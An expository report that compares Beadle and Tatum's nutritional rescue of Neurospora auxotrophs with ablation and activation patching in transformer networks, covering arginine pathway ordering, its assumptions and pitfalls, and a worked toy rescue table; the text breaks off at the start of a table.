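# Beadle–Tatum nutritional rescue applied to neural networks: locating components and ordering computational steps by ablation and patching

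## Auxotrophs, ablation and patching: the terms and the question

Nutritional rescue is a technique from genetics for finding which step of a chain of chemical reactions an organism has lost. In the 1940s, George Beadle, Edward Tatum and their colleagues irradiated a bread mould, *Neurospora crassa*, picked out strains that could no longer grow on a bare diet, and fed those strains one compound after another until one let them grow again. The compound that worked pointed to the missing step. By comparing several such strains, they worked out the order of the steps.

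Researchers who study the internals of trained neural networks use two techniques that resemble this. In ablation, they replace the output of one part of the network so that it no longer contributes. In patching, they overwrite an internal value with one saved from another run. Can a patched-in value show which step an ablated network has lost, and in what order the steps run, as a supplement can for a mutant mould?

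### Genes, enzymes and auxotrophs

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes some product, usually a protein. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up one particular chemical reaction. A mould builds its own amino acids and most of its vitamins through biosynthetic pathways, which are series of reactions in which each enzyme converts the compound that the previous enzyme produced. The compounds along the way are called intermediates. A mutation that destroys one enzyme blocks the pathway, and the cell cannot make any of the compounds past the block. An auxotroph is a mutant that cannot make a compound it needs because of such a block, so it grows only when supplied with that compound or an intermediate from past the block. *Auxotrophy from bioenergetic demand* (Johnstone and Self, 2026) recounts that Bernard Davis and Elizabeth Mingioli proposed the word in 1950 for mutants of the bacterium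 *E. coli*.

Suppose a mould turns compound A into B, B into C, and C into D, and needs D to grow. A strain that cannot turn A into B grows if given B, C or D. A strain that cannot turn B into C grows if given C or D, but not B, which it already makes but cannot convert. A strain that cannot turn C into D grows only if given D. So a strain that more compounds can rescue is blocked earlier in the pathway, and a compound that rescues more strains comes later in it. We can therefore order the steps from growth tests alone, without observing the enzymes. The arginine mutants of *Neurospora* are the classic real example.

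Nutritional rescue requires a stock of candidate compounds. In his Nobel lecture, *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora*, Beadle (1958) described the plan as a reversal of the usual procedure. Geneticists had been starting from an inherited trait and looking for its chemical basis, which was slow. He and Tatum started from reactions that chemists already knew and looked for mutations that broke them. They could do this for almost any reaction whose product they could supply through the medium. Researchers studying a neural network have no such stock. Their supplement is a list of numbers copied from another run, and what those numbers represent is often in dispute.

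The biology is also messier than the four-letter example. In *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora*, Beadle and Tatum (1941) expected gene control to range from simple one-to-one relations to very complex ones, and a current textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *The Function of Genes*, notes many exceptions to the rule of one enzyme per gene. A growth requirement also does not always mean that a step is broken. The gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* fails to grow without the amino acid proline, even though it has genes for making it. Johnstone and Self argue that the bacterium uses up proline in its energy metabolism faster than it can replace it, and they point to mutants that have lost the proline-consuming enzyme and grow without added proline. A successful rescue therefore shows what an organism was short of, but the reason for the shortage has to be inferred separately,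 and that inference can be wrong.

### What a transformer computes

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains its methods with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome". This section uses the same prompt to explain the terms.

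The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. The running vectors, one at each token position, are called the residual stream. They pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads first work in parallel to collect information from the current position and earlier ones. Each head computes a set of weights over those positions, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, transforms it with learned matrices and adds the result to the stream. Then an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the stream. The entries just after the nonlinear function are the neurons.

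Only attention heads move information between positions. Whatever the model has stored about the Colosseum can affect the next word only if one or more heads carry it, directly or in stages, from the "Colosseum" tokens to the last position, "in".

At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the last position's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. Since heads and MLP layers only ever add to the stream, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the whole output as one sum:

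logits = (embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

where every term belongs to the last position. There is a small catch: modern models rescale the vector before each block, and the sum splits cleanly into separate contributions only if one treats that rescaling as fixed.

A network's architecture determines much of the order of its computational steps before any experiment starts. A head in layer 9 cannot feed an MLP in layer 4. Heads in the same layer operate in parallel, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) explains, so they cannot feed each other. Beadle and Tatum had no such architecture to guide them. But layer numbers show only which components *could* depend on which. A rescue experiment would have to determine whether the layer 9 head actually uses the layer 4 MLP's output or whether the two affect the logits independently.

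### Ablation

A component is any part of the network the experimenter chooses to intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. Ablation replaces a component's output to remove its contribution. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region suggests that the region contributed to the lost ability. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives "knockout", a term from genetics, as another name for ablation.

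Suppose the target is one attention head, and the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some collection of texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the same head's output on another prompt, such as "The Louvre is in".

These ablations remove different things. Mean ablation keeps what the head contributes to every text and removes only what was specific to this one. Resample ablation substitutes an ordinary signal that belongs to the wrong landmark. An activation of zero has no special meaning in a network, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, so zero ablation is less like deleting a gene than it sounds. Training fitted the later layers to the head's usual outputs, and zero may be very different from those, so part of the damage may come from the unusual replacement value.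 Ferrando and colleagues prefer the word "intervention" because some value always replaces the component's output. The choice of value can change which components look important, a problem that comes up again when deciding what counts as one part.

### Activation patching, in two directions

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on a destination prompt and overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. Later components then compute from the altered value. The usual score is a logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". The chosen place can be coarse, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, or as fine as a single neuron. Other names for the procedure include interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

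Suppose the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the model then predicts "Rome" despite the Louvre prompt, the patched activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, which is the same operation as resample ablation with the corrupted prompt as the source. If the model no longer predicts "Rome", the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two directions as symmetric, because they give different results whenever a behaviour requires two components together or needs only one of the two.

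The corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can find. Patching between the Colosseum and the Louvre picks out activations that differ between the two landmarks. An activation that encodes only that the sentence is in English has the same value in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the second prompt to find where the model handles the prompt's language. They compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find what selects the attribute.

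Path patching restricts a patch to one later component, whereas an ordinary patch reaches all of them. The input to any component is a sum of earlier outputs, so an experimenter can change one term in the sum for a chosen receiver and leave it as it would have been for the others. Suppose an early head and a later MLP both affect the answer. The head may act only through the MLP, or it may act directly on the logits while the MLP just takes the head's output as input and boosts the signal. Ordinary patching of the head can't distinguish these cases, but path patching can. Of all these techniques, it bears most directly on whether one step depends on another. It has no real counterpart in the mould, where a compound that has entered the cell is available to any enzyme that can use it.

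### The proposed correspondence

| In the mould | In the network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A mutation that destroys one enzyme | Ablation of one component | The mutant has lived with its loss since it was a spore; an ablation lasts for one run and leaves the trained weights alone |
| The growth medium | The input prompt | A prompt supplies material and also sets the task |
| An intermediate compound | An intermediate value, held in an activation | A compound is one substance; an activation can carry several quantities at once |
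| A compound added to the medium | An activation patched in from another run | The compound diffuses; the patch lands at one layer and one position |
| Growth | Task score, such as the logit difference | "Rome" can gain on "Paris" because the model improved or because the patch damaged "Paris" |

The table omits the buildup of intermediate compounds because it has no counterpart in a network. When a pathway is blocked, the compound just before the block can pile up. The physician Archibald Garrod used this at the start of the twentieth century to explain alcaptonuria, an inherited disease in which unprocessed homogentisic acid turns the urine black. In a transformer, an unused value does not build up behind an ablated component, because the network computes it only once, at its usual size.

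The table also implies an experiment that is not part of standard patching. A proper rescue combines ablation, which only disables a component, with denoising, which only supplies a value. The experimenter first runs the intact network on the clean prompt and saves an intermediate value. They then run the same prompt with a component ablated to measure how far the score drops. In a third run, they keep the component ablated and patch in the saved value at a later point in the network. The recovery fraction, which is the score regained divided by the score lost, fills one cell of a rescue table with a row for each block and a column for each supplement.

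A supplement must be partial to be informative. If the patch restores the entire residual stream at every position after the ablated component, the output must return to normal, whatever the component did. Similarly, a mould strain with a block anywhere in an amino acid's pathway will grow if fed the finished amino acid, so its growth doesn't show which step it lost.

This report examines an analogy. No established method for neural networks is called nutritional rescue or auxotroph rescue, or is named after Beadle and Tatum. Three related papers borrow other ideas from biology, but none of them disables a step and then supplies its product. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) took ablation from neuroscience. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) groups components that respond together to changes in the data, as biologists group genes whose activity rises and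 falls together. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) is the closest of the three, and uses the geneticists' term "epistasis" for the effect of ablating two components jointly minus the sum of their separate effects.

Epistasis matters here because the mould argument rests on the assumption that the rest of the cell works as before, so that each strain can be interpreted separately. That assumption is risky for networks. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect activation patching assigns to a component includes interaction terms, which measure how much the component's influence depends on the state of the others.

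### A disabled component and a corrupted input

People describe two different experiments as "breaking the model and seeing what fixes it". In one, the experimenter disables a component and leaves the prompt unchanged. In the other, the experimenter corrupts the prompt, by changing the landmark or adding random noise to its embeddings, and leaves every component intact.

Normal *Neurospora* needs sugar, some inorganic salts and one vitamin, biotin. A healthy strain stops growing without biotin and resumes when it is restored. This shows that the mould needs biotin from outside, but it does not locate a lost step, because the mould has not lost one. An auxotroph, by contrast, fails to grow on a medium that would satisfy any normal strain. The supplement that restores growth is evidence about which gene is at fault only in this second case.

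Corrupting the input resembles withholding the biotin. Every head and MLP layer still works normally, but on the wrong input, and a denoising patch that restores the answer "Rome" has supplied the missing information somewhere along its route. The experiment shows which activations are enough to carry that information to the output, but not which component produced it, since an activation in a middle layer already reflects all the computation upstream. Ablation resembles the mutation. "Colosseum" is still in the prompt and the other components still receive it, so some of them may produce the answer by another path, which they can't do when the prompt is corrupted.

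Noising falls in between. It counts as a block because the prompt is clean and one component's output is wrong, but the replacement is an output that would make sense for a different prompt, much as if an enzyme had started making a related compound.

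## Arginine mutants of Neurospora: finding blocked steps and their order

To order the steps of a pathway, Beadle and Tatum needed many living strains of mould, each with one reaction broken. Most mutations that destroy a vital reaction kill the organism, so geneticists had studied traits that an organism can survive without, such as flower colour. Beadle and Tatum suspected that this choice had led people to believe that genes control only "superficial" characters. Auxotrophs, which are mutants that cannot make a compound they need, avoid the problem because they survive when that compound is added to their growth medium.

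### The 1941 procedure

They exposed asexual spores to radiation and crossed them with a strain of the opposite mating type. They then isolated the resulting sexual spores and grew each one separately on "complete medium", a rich mixture containing yeast extract. A sexual spore of *Neurospora* carries a single set of genes, so no second copy can hide a loss, and it grows into a genetically uniform culture. Next they moved a little of each culture to "minimal medium", which contains only sugar, salts and biotin. A culture that grew on complete medium but not on minimal medium had lost the ability to make something that the yeast extract supplied.

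To find the substance a mutant could not make, Beadle and Tatum added different supplements to minimal medium and checked which ones restored growth. Norman Horowitz, who joined the group in 1942, published the slides Beadle used to explain this method in lectures in *Fifty Years Ago* (1991). One slide shows a row of tubes, each with a different vitamin added. The mutant grows only in the tube with pantothenic acid.

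The last stage was to cross the mutant with a normal strain. *Neurospora* keeps the eight spores from one round of sexual cell division together in a sac, so an experimenter can test all eight. If the mutant and the normal strain differ in one relevant gene, four spores in every sac need the supplement and four do not. If two unlinked mutations each caused the requirement, many sacs would contain six or eight spores that needed the supplement. The crosses gave the four-to-four split expected from a difference in one gene.

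Beadle recalled that he and Tatum feared a long run of failures, so they prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any. The 299th spore gave a strain that needed vitamin B6, and the 1,085th gave one that needed vitamin B1. The 1941 paper described both strains and a third that needed p-aminobenzoic acid, but it reported inheritance only for the B6 strain.

Rescuing a strain like number 299 with the finished vitamin shows which pathway has failed but not which step. To find the step, an experimenter needs several strains that require the same end product, and some of the pathway's intermediates to feed them.

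### Seven genes and three supplements

The arginine mutants met both conditions. Arginine is an amino acid, and the Stanford laboratory had collected a series of strains that would not grow without it. Hans Krebs and Kurt Henseleit had already proposed a cycle in mammalian liver, in which ornithine becomes citrulline, citrulline becomes arginine, and arginine breaks down to ornithine again. Srb and Horowitz (1944), in *The ornithine cycle in Neurospora and its genetic control*, used the mutants to demonstrate a similar cycle in the mould and to assign steps in it to single genes. Tatum and Beadle (1945), in *Biochemical Genetics of Neurospora*, counted at least seven genes in arginine synthesis. Four acted before ornithine, two between ornithine and citrulline, and one between citrulline and arginine.

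The growth responses of these strains form the biological rescue table. A normal strain grows in every column.

| Block | Genes known in 1945 | Nothing added | Ornithine | Citrulline | Arginine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ornithine | 4 | no growth | growth | growth | growth |
| Ornithine to citrulline | 2 | no growth | no growth | growth | growth |
| Citrulline to arginine | 1 | no growth | no growth | no growth | growth |

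Textbooks usually present a simplified version. Memorial University's *Arginine nutritional mutants* assigns one gene and one enzyme to each of the three steps, and Macmillan's *"One gene, one polypeptide" analysis of a Neurospora crassa auxotroph* credits the experiment to Beadle and Tatum. The growth patterns are the same, but the number of genes per step affects what the table can resolve.

Tatum and Beadle stated the rule behind the table as a prediction. A compound that comes before the blocked reaction should be inactive, and a compound that comes after it should work about as well as the end product. To put this in symbols, let the pathway be a chain of compounds x₀ → x₁ → … → xₙ, where step i makes xᵢ from the compound before it. Then

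supplement xⱼ rescues a block at step i exactly when j ≥ i.

Ornithine rescues mutants in four genes, citrulline rescues mutants in those four and two others, and arginine rescues mutants in all seven. Because each set contains the one before, the pathway must make ornithine first, then citrulline, then arginine. Four of the known genes therefore act before ornithine, two between ornithine and citrulline, and one between citrulline and arginine.

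A strain that needs arginine could grow on both ornithine and citrulline, on neither, on citrulline only or on ornithine only. Strains that grow on both or on neither fit either order of the two compounds. Only the strains that grow on citrulline but not on ornithine show that ornithine comes first. If the laboratory had missed the two genes whose mutants grow this way, it would have had five arginine genes and no way to order the two intermediates by growth. Of the four possible results, only growth on ornithine alone would have contradicted the order that Srb and Horowitz inferred.

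The number of supplements also limits how many steps can be told apart. The four genes that act before ornithine have identical rows in the table, so their order can't be read from it. Tatum and Beadle described these genes' reactions as unknown. Other workers later separated some of the genes with another compound, acetylornithine. Mutants of *arg-5* grow on it, although much less well than on arginine, and mutants of *arg-4* do not, which puts the *arg-5* step earlier.

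Growth tests also could not have revealed the whole cycle. Arginine rescues every strain in the table, so the results would be the same whether or not arginine then breaks down to ornithine. Work on liver had already suggested to Srb and Horowitz which compounds to try.

### Checks on the table

A successful rescue shows that the mould can turn a compound into what it needs, but the normal mould may never make that compound. An enzyme might happen to convert the supplement even though the usual route goes another way. Tatum and Beadle therefore looked for mutants that accumulated the proposed intermediate.

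Their best case was the synthesis of another amino acid, tryptophan. Strain 10575 could make tryptophan from indole but not from anthranilic acid, so it seemed to lack the step between anthranilic acid and indole. Because the strain also produced anthranilic acid but could not convert it further, Tatum and Beadle concluded that anthranilic acid must be an intermediate. They had similar evidence for thiamin (vitamin B1), which the mould makes by joining two smaller molecules, a thiazole and a pyrimidine. Strain 9185 produced both molecules but could not join them.

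Intermediates usually did not accumulate, though. Many were unstable and reacted further as fast as they formed, and others built up only in a narrow range of conditions. In *Discussion Following Reading of Lindegren's and Tatum and Beadle's Papers*, the printed record of the questions after the 1945 talk, a questioner named Cori asked why a mould would keep making intermediates when the experimenter was supplying the final product. Beadle replied that it stopped if the supply was generous. A mutant that needed adenine accumulated a purple pigment when given just enough adenine "to tease it a little", and none when given plenty.

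Cross-feeding, in which one mutant supplies a substance that another lacks, was a more flexible check and predated the mould work. In 1935 Beadle and Boris Ephrussi transplanted developing eyes between fruit fly larvae. Flies with the *vermilion* or *cinnabar* mutation have bright red eyes because they lack a brown pigment. Both kinds of eye developed normal colour in a normal host. When transplanted between the mutants, a vermilion eye became normal in a cinnabar host, but a cinnabar eye stayed red in a vermilion host. Neither eye should have gained the pigment if both mutants lacked the same substance, and both eyes should have gained it if the mutants lacked two unrelated substances.

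They explained the asymmetry with a chain of two reactions. The first converts a precursor into one substance, and the second converts that substance into another, which becomes pigment. *Vermilion* blocks the first reaction and *cinnabar* the second. A cinnabar host accumulates the substance between the two blocks, and a vermilion eye can use it because its second reaction still works. A vermilion host makes neither substance, so it cannot help a cinnabar eye. Two transplants thus gave the order of the steps years before chemists identified the substances as kynurenine and 3-hydroxykynurenine.

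Tatum and Beadle reported the same pattern in the mould. Strain 47904, which needed choline, produced an unidentified compound that could replace choline for strain 34486, which was blocked at an earlier step. When the geneticist Hermann Muller asked whether one mutant's product would always let another grow, Beadle said it would if the substance was stable. Cross-feeding resembles activation patching more closely than ordinary feeding does, because the experimenter takes the supplement from another organism and doesn't have to know what it is.

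Counting genes required a third check, because two strains with the same growth requirement might have mutations in one gene or in two. Threads of *Neurospora* can fuse into a heterocaryon, a mould that contains nuclei from both parents in shared cell fluid. If one parent has lost the enzyme that makes ornithine's precursor and the other has lost the enzyme that turns ornithine into citrulline, each set of nuclei provides the enzyme the other lacks, and the fused mould grows on minimal medium. If both parents have lost the same enzyme, the fused mould still cannot grow on it. Geneticists call this a complementation test. Together with crosses, it let the Stanford group count seven arginine genes.

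### What a double mutant shows

Experimenters can also combine two blocks in one organism. A mould with one block before ornithine and another between citrulline and arginine grows only on arginine, like a strain with the later block alone, because it can't convert ornithine or citrulline to arginine. A strain with only the later block might accumulate citrulline, but the double mutant does not, because the earlier block stops the supply. Any compound that builds up in the double mutant comes from before the earlier block, as in a strain with that block alone.

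Epistasis is the masking of one mutation's effect by another, a narrower sense than the one in *Structure is not mechanism*. *From Classical Genetics to Quantitative Genetics to Systems Biology* (Aylor and Zeng, 2008) describes the classical test, which compares a double mutant with both single mutants to see which one it matches. This test could not order the arginine genes if the strains were scored only by growth on minimal medium, because both single mutants and the double mutant would fail to grow whichever gene acts first. Aylor and Zeng find the same problem whenever the upstream gene switches the downstream gene on, since deleting either gene has a similar effect. In the arginine work, the strains are distinguished by which supplements let them grow.

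Regulatory pathways have no supplements of this kind, because each step passes on a state, on or off, instead of a compound. In a well-studied example from yeast, the protein Gal4 turns on the genes for digesting the sugar galactose. Gal80 keeps Gal4 inactive when there is no galactose. When galactose enters the cell, Gal3 becomes active and stops Gal80 from inhibiting Gal4. The order is therefore *GAL3*, then *GAL80*, then *GAL4*, and each of the first two represses the next.

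In *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data*, Phenix, Morin and colleagues (2011) recovered this order from deletions. They attached a gene for a fluorescent protein to the control region of one of the digestion genes and measured how much of the protein the yeast made. Deleting *GAL3* or *GAL4* cut the output by 98% when galactose was present, and deleting *GAL80* raised it a hundredfold when galactose was absent. The *GAL3* and *GAL4* mutants were indistinguishable, so comparing them directly did not show which gene acts first.

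The order came from comparing *GAL3* and *GAL4* with *GAL80*. Gal3 counteracts Gal80, which holds back Gal4. Deleting *GAL80* therefore masks the loss of *GAL3*, and deleting *GAL4* masks the loss of *GAL80*. In both pairs, the double mutant behaves like the mutant of the downstream gene.

The same study shows how this reading can reverse. Phenix and colleagues also measured growth, which depends on the enzymes that digest galactose. Deleting *GAL7* reduced growth in galactose by 92%, but deleting *GAL1*, which acts earlier, reduced it by only 68%. A major reason is that the *GAL7* mutant accumulates galactose-1-phosphate, which is toxic, and the *GAL1* mutant never makes it. Yeast lacking both genes behaves like the *GAL1* mutant. The upstream deletion therefore masks the downstream one, and the rule for the regulatory chain would order the two genes backwards. Deleting *GAL4* also improves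 the growth of the *GAL7* mutant, with no added nutrient, because without Gal4 the cell does not make the enzyme that produces galactose-1-phosphate.

Phenix and colleagues' fuller method, which measured all single and double deletions with and without galactose, recovered about 80% of the known relationships with no false ones. But they had to combine the growth and fluorescence results, and some relationships did not reflect the mechanism they seemed to. The method correctly placed *GAL4* upstream of *GAL7*, but the growth data supported that order because of the toxic intermediate, not because Gal4 turns *GAL7* on.

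### Where the growth test misled

Some single mutations created two nutritional requirements. One mutant needed both isoleucine and valine. Tatum and Beadle thought this case was consistent with their theory, since the two amino acids are chemically similar and may share a precursor or an enzyme, so one blocked reaction would stop production of both. Strains 17084 and 1090 were harder to explain because they needed both halves of thiamin, the thiazole and the pyrimidine, which have no obvious common origin. Tatum and Beadle suggested that the mutation blocked production of only one half, and that the leftover intermediate reacted with the other half and used it up. They had not shown this, and said the strains would matter greatly for the idea that one gene controls one enzyme.

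According to Newmeyer's *Growth and allelism of arg-11 and adg*, the arginine mutant *arg-11* was first reported to need arginine or citrulline plus either a purine or a pyrimidine, compounds used to build nucleic acids. Ornithine, citrulline and arginine each fail to restore its growth by themselves, so in a table with columns only for those three, the strain would appear to have no block in the pathway.

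Other strains lost their requirement without any change in their genes. Some began to grow after days on a medium that lacked the supplement, which the Stanford group called adaptation. Horowitz relates that strain 299, the original vitamin B6 mutant, grew without the vitamin if the acidity of the medium changed from pH 5 to pH 6. Tatum and Beadle suggested that the mutation might have left an enzyme that worked only in a narrower range of conditions, or that the mould might have two routes for the same synthesis and the mutation had removed only one. The second possibility is a more serious problem for the rescue argument, because the loss of a step can go unnoticed even if the mould normally uses it. Researchers later found backup heads in a transformer that can hide the loss of a component in the same way.

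Strains also differed in whether they adapted. In the 1945 discussion, Tatum described a thiazole-requiring strain that never adapted, however long they left it, and another strain that adapted very well, although it could not join the two halves of thiamin it made. One listener, Goddard, suggested that unused intermediates might slowly build up until they started a new reaction. His idea fitted the second strain but not every case, since Tatum knew of a mutant in the pantothenic acid pathway that did not adapt.

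The mould also handled supplements differently from compounds it made itself. Indole worked better than tryptophan for strain 10575, molecule for molecule, although by the rule they should have worked about equally well, since both come after the strain's block. Tatum and Beadle attributed this to the mould destroying added tryptophan faster than the tryptophan it made from indole inside the cell. One supplement could also interfere with another. Arginine strongly inhibited a mutant that needed lysine, apparently by keeping the mould from using the lysine in its medium. It had no such effect on normal moulds, which made their own lysine.

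Even arginine could fail to rescue a mutant blocked in arginine synthesis. Davis, in *Lethality of Neurospora arginine mutants associated with a factor from wild type*, crossed *arg-12* mutants, which cannot convert ornithine to citrulline, with a particular normal stock. He expected half the offspring to be normal and half to need arginine. Instead, he found normal spores, spores that grew on arginine, and spores that hardly grew even with arginine in a 2:1:1 ratio. This suggested that the normal parent carried a second factor, harmless on its own, that made the *arg-12* mutation lethal in the half of the *arg-12* offspring that inherited it. An experimenter who had seen only those spores would have concluded that *arg-12* had nothing to do with arginine synthesis, or that it also did something else.

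A compound's location in the cell can matter as much as its amount. Davis and Ristow (1983), in *Control of the Ornithine Cycle in Neurospora crassa by the Mitochondrial Membrane*, found that the mould keeps two pools of ornithine. The ornithine it uses to make arginine is inside the mitochondria, and a membrane separates it from the ornithine that forms when arginine breaks down. Ornithine crosses that membrane easily, which helps to explain why adding it to the medium could rescue the early mutants. If it had not crossed, the supplement would have failed in every row of the growth table. Ornithine would then have appeared to come before all seven blocks, or to lie outside the pathway, even though the mould was using it to make arginine.

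The number of genes in a row does not give the number of reactions. Mutants of *arg-1* and mutants of *arg-10* both need arginine and cannot use citrulline, so the growth test assigns both genes to the last step. Either the genes contribute to one reaction, or there are two reactions with an intermediate between them that the experimenter has not supplied, and growth on these three compounds cannot show which. Asked in 1945 about the four genes before ornithine, Tatum said that there must be four different steps. Later in the discussion, Stadler asked whether several genes could affect a single enzyme, and Tatum said he was quite certain there were such cases. If he was right, the four genes could act in fewer than four steps.

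The proline requirement of *C. difficile* is a recent case of a misleading rescue. Johnstone and Self attribute the requirement to high consumption rather than a lost step. The bacterium lacks the usual route from glutamate to proline, but it has genes for making proline from other compounds, including ornithine. As evidence, they cite the mutants that stopped consuming proline and normal cells that other researchers trained to grow without it by lowering the supply in stages. Their explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is right, normal cells short of proline should contain less of it, or turn it over faster, than the mutants do, and they call for experiments to measure this. They also describe *Listeria monocytogenes*, which has the genes to make a group of amino acids but restricts their synthesis through regulation.

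### Delbrück's objection

In 1946 the physicist and biologist Max Delbrück raised the problem of mutants that the laboratory could not find. Suppose that a gene has several functions, and that one of them produces something no medium can replace, such as a molecule too large to enter the cell. A spore that loses this gene dies even on complete medium, so the experimenters discard it and never learn what the gene did. Spores that lose a gene with one function are more likely to be recovered, because a single supplement can make up for the loss. So most recovered mutants might need only one compound because of how the procedure selects them, rather than because most genes have one function.

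The history of the work gave the objection some support. Beadle said in his Nobel lecture that he and Tatum had held the hypothesis of one gene for one enzyme before the *Neurospora* experiments, and had designed the experiments because of it.

Horowitz and Urs Leupold replied in 1951 with mutants whose defects depended on temperature. The laboratory had started looking for these after the discovery that strain 299 responded to acidity, and had added an incubation at 35°C to the usual one at 25°C. A temperature-sensitive mutant has a gene that works at one of these temperatures and fails at the other. If the gene fails at 35°C, an experimenter can grow the strain at 25°C even if no supplement could replace the gene's function. Moving the strain to 35°C on complete medium then shows whether the loss is reparable.

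Using temperature-sensitive mutants avoids the selection that worried Delbrück, at least for genes that can become temperature-sensitive. If most genes had several functions, many of these mutants should die at 35°C on complete medium, because the supplements would have to make up for every lost function. The share that dies is roughly an upper limit on the share of genes with several functions, since it also includes genes with one function whose product cannot enter the cell. Horowitz and Leupold judged the share low enough to support the original theory.

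Kimball Atwood and Mukai got a much higher estimate in 1953 by another method. They kept nuclei with lethal mutations alive in heterocaryons, where healthy nuclei supplied whatever was missing. To explain the difference, they proposed a class of genes that control only indispensable functions and never produce temperature-sensitive mutants. In *Irreparable mutants in Neurospora*, Horowitz calculated that about 85% of the mould's genes would have to belong to this class. He thought it more plausible that the heterocaryon method counted too many mutations as lethal. Atwood and Mukai had tested nuclei that already carried two other mutations, and had grown the mould on a medium containing the sugar sorbose. A mutation that a supplement could repair in an otherwise healthy strain might be fatal in those conditions. Horowitz predicted that about half of their "irreparable" mutants would survive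 on the standard medium once separated from the other two mutations.

The reply made Delbrück's explanation less likely but did not rule it out. The reply assumed that temperature-sensitive genes were a fair sample, which Atwood and Mukai disputed.

Lederberg, in *Comments on Gene-Enzyme Relationship* (1956), raised a further difficulty that no change in the screen could remove. Geneticists can't test a gene in isolation, only compare whole cells that differ in one gene, and the missing enzyme may be an indirect result of that difference. His example was *Salmonella*, a bacterium that swims with threads called flagella, which can be made of either of two proteins. Each protein has its own gene, but several other genes must work before the cell forms any flagella. Someone who knew only which proteins were present would conclude that each of those other genes controls the synthesis of two proteins.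 Lederberg still considered one function per gene the most effective working assumption for experiments, but he denied that genetic evidence alone had established it and expected biochemistry to settle the question.

### What the inference assumes

The arginine argument goes from a pattern of growth to a set of steps in a particular order. It needs these assumptions:

1. **Separate units.** Each block affects one unit that the experimenter can identify again and distinguish from others. In the mould, crosses and complementation tests supplied the evidence.
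2. **A local and complete loss.** The mutation stops one reaction entirely and leaves the other reactions as they were. A leaky enzyme, or an intermediate that poisons the cell or uses up another compound, breaks this assumption.
3. **No other route.** The organism cannot make the product in another way, either immediately or after adapting.
4. **A single chain.** Each compound leads to the next. Where two branches join, as in thiamin synthesis, supplying one branch does not repair the other, and the sets of rescued strains need not be nested.
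5. **Delivery.** The supplement enters the cell, reaches the compartment where the next enzyme works and arrives in a sufficient amount.
6. **Equivalence.** The cell uses the supplied compound as it would use its own, and the compound has no other effect on growth.
7. **A normal intermediate.** The intact organism makes the compound on its way to the product. Rescue alone does not establish this, which is why accumulation mattered.
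8. **A shortage caused by the block.** Growth fails because the organism cannot make enough of the product, and not because it consumes too much or has switched the synthesis off.
9. **Enough blocks.** At least one strain has a block between any two compounds that the experimenter wants to order.
10. **A fair sample.** The method of finding mutants does not exclude the ones that would contradict the conclusion.

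## Small systems whose wiring is known: when rescue gives the right order

The rescue argument is easiest to check on a network whose wiring we know. In this example, the network has three components, A, B and C, and the input is x = 3. A doubles the input, so a = 2x = 6. B adds one to A's output, so b = a + 1 = 7. C triples B's output to give the answer, y = 3b = 21.

### The full rescue table

Here, the experimenter ablates a component by setting its output to zero and letting the later components compute from that. Ablating A lowers b to 1 and y to 3. Ablating B makes y 0 because C triples zero. Ablating C sets y to 0 directly.

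The experimenter then keeps the component ablated and supplies one value saved from the intact run. Each cell gives the resulting y, followed by the recovery fraction.

| Block | Nothing supplied | a = 6 supplied | b = 7 supplied | y = 21 supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 21 (100%) | 21 (100%) | 21 (100%) |
| B | 0 | 0 (0%) | 21 (100%) | 21 (100%) |
| C | 0 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 21 (100%) |

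In full, the formula is:

recovery fraction = (score with block and supplement − score with block) ÷ (intact score − score with block)

The score here is y itself. With A ablated and b supplied, the fraction is (21 − 3) ÷ (21 − 3), or 100%. The denominator is a standard measure of a component's causal importance, which a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines as the intact score minus the score after replacing that component's activations. A rescue experiment adds the numerator, which is the score after rescue minus the score after ablation.

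Supplying a rescues one block, supplying b rescues two, and supplying y rescues all three. Each set of rescued blocks includes the previous one, so the order is a, b, y. The arginine table gave the order of ornithine, citrulline and arginine in the same way.

However, only one cell in this table depends on the wiring, the one where A is ablated and b is supplied. The others could not have come out differently. Supplying an ablated component's own output undoes the ablation, which explains the diagonal. Overwriting y with 21 gives 21 whichever component is ablated. When C's output is zero, nothing supplied before C can help. Because B comes after A, ablating B leaves a at 6, so supplying a changes nothing.

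Beadle's group learned more from each cell because they did not know which enzyme a mutant had lost. In a network, the experimenter chooses which component to disable and already knows the layer order, so has to infer only the dependencies between quantities.

### Same layers, different wiring

The informative cell can distinguish some networks that have the same components in the same layers. In each row below, the intact network has a = 6 and b = 7. Unless the row says otherwise, b = a + 1.

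| Wiring | Intact y | A ablated | A ablated, b supplied | Recovery |
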